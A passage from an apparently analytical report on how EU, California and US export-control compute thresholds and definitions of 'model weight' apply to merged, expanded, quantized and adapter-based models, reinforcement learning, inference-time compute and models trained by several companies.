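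A smaller frontier developer making the same changes would have no framework to apply. Even if it published a new report, it might not mention the filter, because the seven required facts include intended uses and restrictions but not safeguards.

In the EU, the company still has the same model and doesn't need to notify the Commission of a new one. But its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk covers both changes. If it follows the Code of Practice, it should update its report once the tools or the missing filter materially undermine its earlier conclusion that the risks were acceptable. That report goes to the Commission's AI Office, whereas California's is public, so European regulators might learn about the missing filter without the model's users finding out.

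## Merged, expanded and compressed models, and the definition of model weights

Most of the changes discussed so far involve training a model further. Developers can also average two models into one, build a finished model into a larger one, or round or delete weights to make a model smaller. Averaging, rounding and deleting take almost no new computation, so a compute threshold works for the resulting model only if the law specifies which earlier training counts toward it. Some statutory definitions of "model weight" also fit the numbers these methods produce badly.

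### How merging works

The simplest merge takes two models of the same design and averages them position by position. If a weight has the value w_A in the first model and w_B in the second, its value in the merged model is:

w = α × w_A + (1 − α) × w_B

The developer chooses α, the share given to the first model. With α = 0.5, weights of 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.6. Merging takes three operations per weight, so merging two models with 70 billion weights each takes about 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP, half of what it takes to train one of them on a single token.

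Averaging works badly for models trained separately from random starting weights. Each layer contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. Unit 17 in one model may serve the same function as unit 4,021 in the other, so averaging position by position mixes unrelated functions. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that reorder the units to match before averaging.

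Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly avoid this problem, because their units start in the same order and fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly. Call the base weight b, and the changes that two fine-tuning runs made to it d_A and d_B. The average is then:

α × (b + d_A) + (1 − α) × (b + d_B) = b + α × d_A + (1 − α) × d_B

The merged model keeps the whole base and a share of each change.

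This kind of averaging became known in 2022 as "model soups". A developer fine-tunes one model several times with different settings, then averages the resulting models instead of keeping only the best. Researchers first tested it on image models and later applied it to language models. The survey also describes Model Ratatouille, a method that starts the fine-tuning runs from versions already tuned for other tasks. According to the survey, averaging the models from these runs produced one that handled unfamiliar kinds of data better, but models combined without structure often interfere destructively with each other. Developers also merge models for release, as the Olmo team did.

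*Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) averages Qwen models of different sizes, after mechanically adapting their dimensions to match. Mixing in a small share of one model could add some of its abilities while preserving the other model's behaviour, without any training. The results depended on the pair of models, the direction of the merge, the share mixed in and the task, and gains on one task could come with losses on another. The experiments covered one family of models and did not test safety broadly, though the study warns that a merged model may inherit unsafe behaviour from its sources.

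### Counting a shared base once or twice

For the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission's annex tells providers to include the compute used to train all the combined weights. It does not explain what to do when the combined models share a base model.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tunes two copies with 10^23 each, and averages them. Adding the two models' totals gives 1.22 × 10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25. Counting the base only once gives 6.2 × 10^24, below it. The table compares the two readings for this and three other merges.

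| Models merged | Base counted once | Base counted for every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tunes of a 6 × 10^24 base, 10^23 each | 6.2 × 10^24 | 1.22 × 10^25 |
| Ten fine-tunes of a 10^24 base, 10^22 each | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| Four copies of a 4 × 10^24 base, each trained on with 2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Two unrelated models of 6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

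Counting the base once is the better reading. The annex's general rule covers the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the developer did the base training only once. The algebra above supports this, since the base appears once in the merged weights. The other reading would put the model in the second row in the same class as the most advanced models, although it took about as much pre-training as Olmo 3. A cautious provider still cannot be sure which reading applies, and the permitted 30% error does not remove the problem, because no single estimate is within 30% of both 6.2 × 10^24 and 1.22 × 10^25.

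The annex has a different gap for models without systemic risk, for which it counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". Averaging involves no training updates, so on a literal reading, a merged model's total could be close to zero, below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. The guidelines allow for this by treating an exceptionally capable model below that threshold as general-purpose.

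The one-third test for downstream modifiers is harder to apply to merges. Suppose a hobbyist averages two published models, each trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the second model's training counts as compute used to modify the first, the hobbyist has added 100% of the first model's training compute and becomes a provider, even though the averaging took only a few minutes. If only the hobbyist's own operations count, no merge could reach the one-third threshold, however much it changed the model. The merging rule doesn't settle this, because it applies to the cumulative total, not to a modifier's share.

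California's wording works better for merged models that share a base. It counts "the original training run", in the singular, plus later fine-tuning by the developer. Suppose a developer trains a base with 9 × 10^25 operations and makes two separate fine-tunes of it with 8 × 10^24 each. Each fine-tuned model totals 9.8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold of 10^26, but averaging the two gives a model with a total of 1.06 × 10^26. The wording is harder to apply to a merge of two unrelated models, because there are two original runs. A regulator could say that the merged model "was trained" using both. The developer could answer that it modified the first model by a merge that took almost no computing.

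### Why inherited weights count at all

A threshold that ignored inherited weights would be easy to avoid. A company could stop training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, copy the weights into a "new" model and start counting again from zero. It could also divide the work between copies and then merge them, as in the third row of the table. No copy in that row has a total above 6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the merged model draws on 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training.

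The rule is over-inclusive for some merges. The two unrelated models in the last row count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP even if they interfere so badly that the merged model is worse than either one. The total also doesn't depend on the share α, so a developer who mixes 5% of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP into one trained with 10^24 has to report 2.1 × 10^25. Small shares did transfer some abilities in the Qwen experiments, which is a reason not to exempt small shares altogether, but the experiments don't suggest that the smaller model gains all of the larger one's abilities.

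Reducing the count in proportion to α would make matters worse, because the same α can help on one task and hurt on another, and a developer near the threshold could choose α to stay below it. A provider whose merge performs poorly can instead use the EU's rebuttal procedure to show that the model is not among the most advanced. California has no such procedure, so an over-inclusive count would matter more there.

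### Growing a trained model

In model expansion, a developer fills part of a larger model with a trained model's weights, fills the rest with copies of existing units or with new starting values, and then continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that the larger model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch, because part of it already works.

They report savings in training compute of between 20% and 76%, taken from several studies:

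- A method called LiGO, starting from models half as big, saved 44.7% for the language model BERT-Base and 22.5% for GPT2-Medium.
- Staged training saved up to 22%, and a multi-level method up to 51.6%.
- Mango saved 39.2% for BERT-Base, 59.9% for GPT-Base and 76.4% for DeiT-B.

The top of the range, 76%, comes from DeiT-B, an image model. The language models are tiny by current standards (BERT-Base has about 110 million weights), so the range is weak evidence about frontier models.

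A legal count of cumulative compute may show a smaller saving than an experiment does. Suppose the half-size model behind the LiGO result for BERT-Base had trained on as many tokens as the full-size model would have needed from scratch. It would have used half as much compute as training the full-size model from scratch. Growing it took another 55.3% of that from-scratch compute, which brings the total to slightly more than training from scratch. A developer who already has the small model still saves compute, but a cumulative count would not show the saving. In another experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the small model took only 1% of the total compute and the saving was about 50%, so the result depends heavily on the starting model's share.

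Pistillo and Villalobos identify two ways in which expansion could let a model avoid a threshold. In one, the original training and the later expansion are each below the threshold but exceed it together. The EU annex now addresses this by counting the training behind any weights used as a starting point, and California's text does the same if one developer carries out both steps. It was unclear whether Executive Order 14110 counted the original training, and SB 1047 would have applied to an expanded model only if the starting model was already covered.

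In the other case, the total compute stays below the threshold, but the model is as capable as one trained with compute above it. For example, a company might train a model with 35 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, using 3.15 × 10^24 FLOP, then expand it to 70 billion weights and train it on another 10 trillion tokens, using 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 7.35 × 10^24 FLOP. If the expanded model matches a 70-billion-weight model trained from scratch on 24 trillion tokens, which would take just over 10^25 FLOP, the company has used 27% less compute and stayed below the EU threshold.

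Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or to 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest reported compute saving. This would cover the company described above. If the saving were only 20%, however, the equivalent EU threshold would be 8 × 10^24, which would not cover the company.

A special threshold would also require a definition of expansion. Pistillo and Villalobos describe it as adding new learnable parameters to a trained model. Developers do this on a very small scale when they add words from a new language to a model's vocabulary, and that should not make the model's threshold five times lower. Expansion is probably better treated as one of many ways to get more capability from each computing operation. Heim and Koessler regard such gains as ordinary progress, which regulators can address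 by reviewing the threshold for everyone.

### Rounding and deleting weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarser scale. With a step size s, the program stores a whole number q and later uses s × q in place of the original weight w:

q = round(w / s)

If s is 0.05, a weight of 0.137 becomes q = 3, and the model then uses 0.15. Storing q in 4 bits allows only 16 values, but it shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes, at 16 bits per weight, to about 35. Pruning deletes individual weights or whole units that have little effect on the output. Moderate quantization or pruning usually preserves most of a model's ability, so developers use both for the copies that customers use.

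Both take so little computation that a law counting only new operations would miss the resulting models. A cumulative count is harder to avoid, because rounding the weights doesn't remove the earlier training operations from the total. Under California law, a 4-bit copy of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations still counts as trained with that many, and under the EU annex it keeps the original's total.

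The same rule can badly overstate what a heavily pruned model can do. If a developer deletes all but one billion of that model's weights, its total is still at least 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A one-billion-weight student that starts from random numbers and trains on 2 trillion tokens of the large model's answers, which the developer has published, has an EU total of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The pruned model's total is about 17,000 times larger, even if the student is the better model. Distinguishing between reusing a model's weights and training on its answers does have a practical advantage, since an inspector can compare two sets of weights for signs of copying much more easily than trace the origin of a student's training text.

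### What the law means by a weight

A law can set a compute threshold without defining "weight", but it needs the definition if it requires developers to protect models from theft. California's SB 53 defines a model weight as a number "in a frontier model that is adjusted through training" and that helps turn inputs into outputs. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. Developers must also report unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, as a critical safety incident, but only if it results in death or bodily injury.

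A strict reading of "adjusted through training" excludes an averaged weight, because a program calculated it from two trained weights. It excludes rounded weights for the same reason, along with the step size s, which is needed to use them. A court would probably avoid this result by reading the phrase as describing the kind of number involved, since it would be odd to make a company protect the original weights but not the compressed copy, which is easier to steal and run. The requirement of death or injury limits the incident duty far more than the definition does, because even the theft of every weight would not trigger this part of the duty unless death or injury resulted.

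The Commerce Department's export control rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), quotes the definition in Executive Order 14110. The order covered numerical parameters within an AI model that help determine its outputs. It did not require training to have adjusted them, so it fits averaged and rounded weights. The export rule itself controlled "parameters", meaning "any value learned during training". That raises the same doubt as California's wording, but a note on models made abroad lists quantization among the techniques of further training. Engineers would find this odd, because most quantization is only rounding and involves no training, but it keeps the rounded copies inside the rule.

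| Number | SB 53 | Executive Order 14110 | Export rule of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained weight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average of two trained weights | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Rounded weight | Probably | Yes | Yes, if quantization counts as training |
| Step size stored with rounded weights | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| Adapter stored as a separate file | Doubtful until loaded | Doubtful until loaded | Probably |

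### Adapters as legal objects

Adapters leave the base model's weights frozen and hold the trained changes separately. In the common "low-rank" form, an adapter consists of two thin tables of numbers, B and A, for each large table W in the base model. The program uses:

W + B × A

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights. If B is 5,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 5,000, the adapter contains only 160,000 numbers, or 0.64% as many.

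Training adjusted the numbers in an adapter, but they are not "in" a frontier model while they are stored in a separate file. This could matter if a developer publishes a base model and keeps an adapter secret, because under the strict reading of SB 53, a stolen adapter file contains no model weights. A thief can download the base model legally and needs to steal only the adapter, which may add the one dangerous ability that the developer decided not to release.

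A developer can also add B × A to W permanently and delete the adapter. The model behaves as before apart from small rounding differences, but the change is now plainly part of its weights. A definition of fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights, such as SB 1047's, may not cover adapter training, which doesn't change those weights. The EU count refers to parameter updates "in the model", and should include adapter training at least when the provider releases the base and adapter together.

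A better definition would cover any number produced by training, and any number calculated from such numbers to serve the same purpose, wherever the developer stores it. This would include averaged weights, rounded weights, step sizes and adapters without calling rounding training. It would exclude the model's answers, because they are results of the calculation rather than numbers the model uses to perform it.

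### The export rule on model weights

The January 2025 rule added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the export control list for the weights of the most advanced closed models. A company would have needed a licence or an exception to send them to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold at 10^26 operations, though its explanation describes this both as "more than" 10^26 and as 10^26 "or more". The total included fine-tuning and other later training, but not collecting and curating training data. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips that were subject to American export rules.

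Published weights were exempt. The agency reasoned that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that small companies and independent researchers benefited from them. The exemption also covered published models that somebody had trained further, if the added training took no more than the higher of two amounts:

- 2 × 10^25 operations
- 25% of the operations defined in a second note

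That note refers to the operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. Read this way, the limit was the same for every published base model. If matching the best open model took 6 × 10^25 operations, 25% would be 1.5 × 10^25, so the fixed amount of 2 × 10^25 would apply. If it took 2 × 10^26, a company could add up to 5 × 10^25 operations to any published model. The EU's one-third test instead depends on each base model, so a small one has a low limit.

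The second note also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. Controlling them made little sense when anyone could download a better model. The exemption worked like a threshold that rose as open models improved, and it depended on benchmark results as well as operations. Exporters could classify their own models or ask the agency to do it.

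These exemptions did not address merging. If a company averaged a published model with a secret one, the result might have much of the secret model's ability without any additional training. The company could easily have met the limit on added training, although the agency could have argued that the secret model's weights remained controlled after the merge.

### Controls on weights in December 2026

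No company ever had to comply with the rule. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so on 19 November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removes ECCN 4E091. The new rule focuses on chips and on overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

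Between those dates, the department restricted two models by name. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

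The June order went further than the 2025 rule by treating access to a model as an export. The 2025 rule expressly put no new restrictions on customers' use of a model over the internet, which never gives them its weights. The order named the models it covered, so it needed no compute threshold or definition of weights.

With the list entry gone and the June order lifted, an American developer has no published threshold for the number of operations to check before sending weights abroad. It may still need a licence, because export rules on particular recipients and uses can apply to items without their own list entry. The department could also issue another order like the one in June, and the developer could hardly predict which models it would cover.

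## Reinforcement learning and computation spent when the model is used

Reinforcement learning uses many operations to produce and score the text that the model learns from, whereas in pre-training nearly every operation helps to adjust the weights. It also teaches a model to reason at length, so each answer takes more computation after release. A law that counts training compute has to specify which parts of reinforcement learning to include and whether computation at the time of use matters.

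### Where the operations go

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and training favours attempts that score above the average for that problem. Each batch of attempts comes from the newly updated model, so the developer has to keep generating more. If all the attempts at a problem get the same score, they contribute nothing to training, although they took as much computation to generate as any others. Some developers therefore filter out such problems or discard the attempts.

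By the usual estimates, a model with P weights needs about 2P operations to generate a token and 6P to train on it. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, training takes three-quarters of the operations and generation takes the rest. Checking a numerical answer adds almost nothing. A reward model, a separate model trained to score attempts, adds about 2 operations per token for each of its own weights.

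Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, counted these parts separately while training adapters for small Qwen models on mathematics. They kept total computation roughly fixed and varied the share used for updates. For a model with 3 billion weights and simple rule-based scoring, the most successful runs used about 72% of their FLOP for updates. With a 7-billion-weight reward model, the share was about 44%. The simple arithmetic gives 75% and 47%, though the close match is partly luck, because adapters take less computation to train. The overhead of a reward model can't be insignificant when it is more than twice as large as the model it scores, although *RLBoost* (2025) describes this overhead as generally insignificant.

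Generation takes a much larger share when measured in time. It took 49% to 58% of each training step in Gholipour and colleagues' runs, and they cite other measurements of 70% to over 90%. *SortedRL* (2026) explains that a chip generating text has to keep loading the model's weights from memory, which limits its speed more than the arithmetic does. Ettinger and colleagues used 20 machines to generate attempts for the 32-billion-weight Olmo model and 8 to update it, and the 8 updating machines spent 75% of their time waiting. They estimate that generation used about 5 times as much computing as updates for this model, and 14 times as much for their 7-billion-weight model. The method that gives 14 for the small model would give 10 for the large one. These ratios compare time on the chips, so they are a poor measure of the number of operations.

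This difference makes chip records a poor guide to the number of operations counted under the law. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think took about 113,000 chip-hours. At 50% of peak speed, the figure in the European Commission's example, that comes to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. At 5% to 20%, it is between 2 × 10^22 and 8 × 10^22 FLOP. The run took 12% as many chip-hours as the initial pre-training, but probably only 2% to 8% as many operations.

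### The share of training that is now reinforcement learning

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning for the first reasoning models raised the total cost of training by only about 1%.

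At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. That November, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this level but were probably close. Digital Applied reports that the later training of Cursor's Composer 1.5 took more compute than the pre-training of its base model. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* traces the 85% figure for Composer 2.5 to Cursor's launch graphic, where it covers all of Cursor's added training, not only reinforcement learning.

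Nearly all of these figures come from companies' launch material, which doesn't explain what the companies counted. The figures do show that reinforcement learning's share has risen from almost nothing to half or more in some models. That share may not keep rising. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the best split of a budget always gives pre-training the largest share, and reinforcement learning's share first grows and then shrinks as the budget increases.

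### Two meanings of "training compute" in the EU

Under the European Commission's annex, whether a model is presumed to have systemic risk depends on its cumulative compute. For other models, "training compute" means only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".

The count for Composer 2 was uncertain because generating attempts may not contribute "directly" to an update. The training program runs its own forward pass when it updates the weights, so the earlier generation looks more like producing training data, which the annex mentions only for the cumulative total. However, common methods compare the model's current probability for each token with its probability when the attempt was generated, so the update formula does use numbers from the generation stage. Excluding generation is still the more natural reading, because "directly" would otherwise exclude very little.

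Under the cumulative meaning, the compute used to generate all the attempts counts, including the discarded ones, because they are private synthetic data. The compute used to run a reward model should also count, because its scores contribute to the capabilities of the model being trained. But providers may leave out the compute used to train the reward model or a value function, which predicts how well an unfinished attempt will turn out.

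In the example below, a developer pre-trains a model with 50 billion weights, then has it write 20 trillion tokens of attempts. A reward model with 100 billion weights scores all of them, and the developer trains on the most useful quarter.

| Step | Tokens | FLOP | Direct updates only | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 10 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating attempts | 20 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | Probably left out | Counts |
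| Scoring attempts | 20 trillion | 4.0 × 10^24 | Left out | Counts |
| Updating the weights | 5 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Training the reward model | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | Left out | Left out |
| Total | | 1.17 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The model is just above the 10^25 threshold by the cumulative count and at less than half the threshold by the other count. The provider can't choose the lower figure, because the threshold applies to the cumulative count.

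The narrower meaning matters more for downstream modifiers. Suppose another company downloads the pre-trained model and does the reinforcement learning itself, training on only 2 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens. Its updates take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of the original training, which is below the one-third line. Its whole programme, including the attempts, takes 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 220%. The finished model's cumulative total is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so it has no systemic risk and the narrower meaning applies. The company has therefore used more than twice as much compute as the original developer without becoming the provider. This is a poor result for a rule meant to identify companies that have more or less built their own model. The Commission could fix this by counting the attempts for modifiers too.

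### Reward models and safety training

Leaving the training of reward models out of the compute count matters little when those models are small. But a developer could use a great deal of compute to train an excellent reward model, then use it to train another model whose counted compute is modest. The count would then omit some of the compute behind the second model's abilities, as it does under the exemption for teacher models.

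The exemption applies even when the reward model is the model being trained. But training a model to judge its own answers changes its weights, and under another passage in the annex, providers are to include any compute that directly changes the weights. The two passages conflict, and the annex doesn't specify which prevails.

Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a project uses, including compute used to train the reward model. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a threshold doesn't discourage it. The annex excludes safety testing from the count, but not safety training. The exemption would be hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where one run may make a model both more useful and more careful. Casper and colleagues would require a written justification that an auditor could check.

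### Which operations California counts

The State of California includes computing "for" reinforcement learning in SB 53's total but doesn't specify which operations that covers. If every number in the table were ten times larger, the possible totals would be:

- 4.5 × 10^25 with only the updates
- 6.5 × 10^25 with the attempts as well
- 1.05 × 10^26 with the scoring as well
- 1.17 × 10^26 with the training of the reward model as well

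Only the last two exceed the threshold of 10^26. Generation almost certainly counts, since reinforcement learning requires attempts. Scoring probably counts too, because it is part of every round. The case for including the reward model's training is weaker, because that run trains a different model, but the result here is the same with or without it.

California also counts integer operations, which make up most of the operations in ordinary software. When a model learns to program, the developer scores its attempts by running the programs it wrote. Running these programs probably takes few operations compared with running the model, but the statute doesn't exclude them.

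### Computation at the time of use

A finished model can use very different amounts of computation on the same question. It can reason for 100 times as many tokens, or write many answers and keep the best. It can also use tools, including ones added after release. None of this changes its weights. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Without searching ahead, the trained program had a rating of 3,055, about the level of the best human players. With search, the same program reached 5,185.

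The compute thresholds in the laws and bills covered here all count operations used in training, so they exclude computation spent when the model is used. Pistillo and Villalobos described this gap at the end of 2024. Drawing on a 2023 study, they estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request could replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Performance usually levelled off after that. In mathematics and coding it kept improving, and 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more compute per request could replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

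They proposed converting the extra computation into an equivalent amount of training and adding it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as a 10^26 model if its developer ran it with about 1,000 times the normal compute per request. (They describe the increase as three orders of magnitude, but their example uses a 10,000-fold increase.) They doubted that regulators could enforce such a rule, since hundreds of models had used more than 10^23 FLOP and any of them might qualify. The rule would also be hard to apply to models with public weights, because users decide how long the model reasons and how many attempts it makes, so the developer can't know the total before release.

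Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1, showing scores on the AIME mathematics contest. Using 100 times more compute for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more compute at use. Later models fitted this pattern. OpenAI's o3, trained with about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1, reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens.

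Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that using extra compute when a model is run is often the cheaper option if the model can already do the task. But it is cautious about the figure of 10,000, because Ord read the slopes from a few points on a company's charts. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one small-scale study, a newer method raised scores more than twice as much as a common older one for the same increase in compute.

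Ord's work adds little about how much pre-training compute can be replaced by compute spent when the model is used, which matters most for a threshold. He estimates that 1,000 times more compute during use has about the same effect as 100 times more pre-training, but he relies partly on the same 2023 study that Pistillo and Villalobos used.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but Epoch AI concluded that it very likely took less compute to train. That would make it the first GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor.

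Its explanation is that the new reasoning methods let developers cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustrative figures, a model given $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the improved later training performs as well as one given $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older later training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have needed more experiments and training data, and more time than competition allowed. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, suggests in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

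At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million per 10^25 operations, the larger budget buys 2.9 × 10^26 operations and the smaller one 3.1 × 10^25. Both models would be above the European threshold, but only the weaker one would be above the American threshold. Epoch AI meant its dollar figures only as an illustration, so they don't show where GPT-5 itself falls. But the example shows that when methods improve, a fixed threshold can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. Under SB 53, the company would still be a frontier developer because of its earlier model, and would still need a safety framework if it was large enough, but it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for the stronger model.

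The comparison covers only the final training runs. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary. Tripling the compute used for reinforcement learning adds only 2% to total training compute when it starts at 1% of the total, but doubles the total when it starts at half. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there appears to be no public estimate of its training compute.

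Other signs suggest that total training compute is rising again. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that Cursor and SpaceXAI are training a much larger model from scratch with ten times more total compute. EconoTimes gives a figure of roughly 10^27 operations for the leading models of 2026, which would be ten times the American threshold, but the figure comes from a political dispute over where to set the threshold.

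### Whether thresholds still find the right developers

Ord describes how a threshold could fail. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if somebody used 10,000 times more compute to run it. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the cost of that extra compute might deter developers, since they would pay it again for every request.

Cost is a real obstacle to offering such a service to millions of people, but someone who wants help with a single weapon could easily afford to use it once. If a model with 100 billion weights makes 10,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it uses 2 × 10^19 FLOP. That costs about $14 at Heim and Koessler's price, and perhaps several times more because chips generate text inefficiently. However, the method works best when a program can check which attempt succeeded, as in mathematics and coding. Picking out the one correct answer among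 10,000 plans for a weapon is much harder.

Ord doesn't conclude that legislators should abandon thresholds. Extra compute during use also improves models that have had a lot of training, so the most capable models will probably still come from developers who spend heavily on training. Extra attempts also stop helping at some point. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of compute during use. If so, a developer can't match the most capable models just by running a small model for longer, and a threshold will still cover the leading companies.

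A training-compute threshold will be less reliable for companies behind the frontier than for those at it. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI offers this as a reply to Ord's worry about lasting costs, but it makes the legal problem worse, because abilities that once needed a model above the threshold become affordable with a smaller one. Epoch AI cautions, however, that models below some size may never have strong general abilities, and that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

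Ord considers a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models that have had further training to reason at length. This would cover many of the smaller reasoning models, but Ord concedes that it would make a simple rule less clear. Regulators would also have to decide how much of this further training is enough for the lower threshold to apply, since most new models have had some.

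Testing can more directly address the compute spent when a model is used. The EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to consider this compute when they assess a model, so they shouldn't test a reasoning model only on quick answers. This duty applies only to models with systemic risk. If a model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and the Commission hasn't designated it as having systemic risk, its developer doesn't have to test what it can do with 10,000 attempts.

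## Who is responsible when several parties build one model?

When one company further trains another's published weights, the model's total training compute can exceed a threshold that neither company exceeded alone. California's SB 53 probably leaves nobody responsible for such a model, and the EU's guidelines have a narrower gap.

### The gap in California

Suppose company A trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations, which costs about $49 million at Heim and Koessler's price, and publishes the weights. Company B, which is unrelated to A, downloads them and trains the model further with 5 × 10^25 operations, for about $35 million. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, more than California's threshold of 10^26.

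A is not a frontier developer, because its model stayed below the threshold and it never intended to exceed it. Whether B is one depends on how subdivisions (h) and (i) of the law interact. As enacted by the State of California, subdivision (h) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power in training it to meet the specifications in subdivision (i). Subdivision (i) sets the threshold and includes computing power for the original training run and for any later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

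If "has used" refers to the person's own computing, B has used only 5 × 10^25 operations and is not a frontier developer, so the frontier model has no frontier developer.

On the other reading, the list in subdivision (i) is part of the specifications, so the original run counts no matter who carried it out. B has then in effect used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier developer.

The wording favours the first reading, under which inherited computing doesn't count. If it did count, the legislature could have covered anyone who trains a frontier model, without a condition on how much computing the person has used. A supporter of the second reading can answer that the condition is there because a company that has just started training has no frontier model yet, and "intends to use" brings it under the law early. That explains the reference to intention, but not why the legislature tied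 the amount to "the person". The law's findings also mention avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier, and add that their models may need further legislation.

Few commentators have discussed the problem. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the bill was pending, adopts the first reading and concludes that companies have no obligations when they fine-tune somebody else's model. A reader replied by quoting subdivision (i) and asking why the original training run wouldn't count. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the threshold as cumulative over initial training and later modifications, and its summary of "frontier developer" omits the condition about the person's own use. This fits the second reading, but the summary doesn't cover a model that two companies trained.

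According to the newsletter post, most large companies are likely to license a base model and customise it instead of building their own. On the first reading, B could have billions of dollars in revenue and still have no duties under SB 53.

### A $700 fine-tune of a frontier model

The second reading closes this gap but covers far too many people. Suppose company C downloads a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends about $700 fine-tuning it with another 10^21. If the original run counts towards C's total, C is a frontier developer too.

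Because of a $700 training run, C would then have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and publish a transparency report if its version was new or substantially modified. If C were a bank with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, it would also need a full safety framework for catastrophic risks.

| Company | Only its own computing counts | Inherited computing counts |
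|---|---|---|
| A: trains a base with 7 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered |
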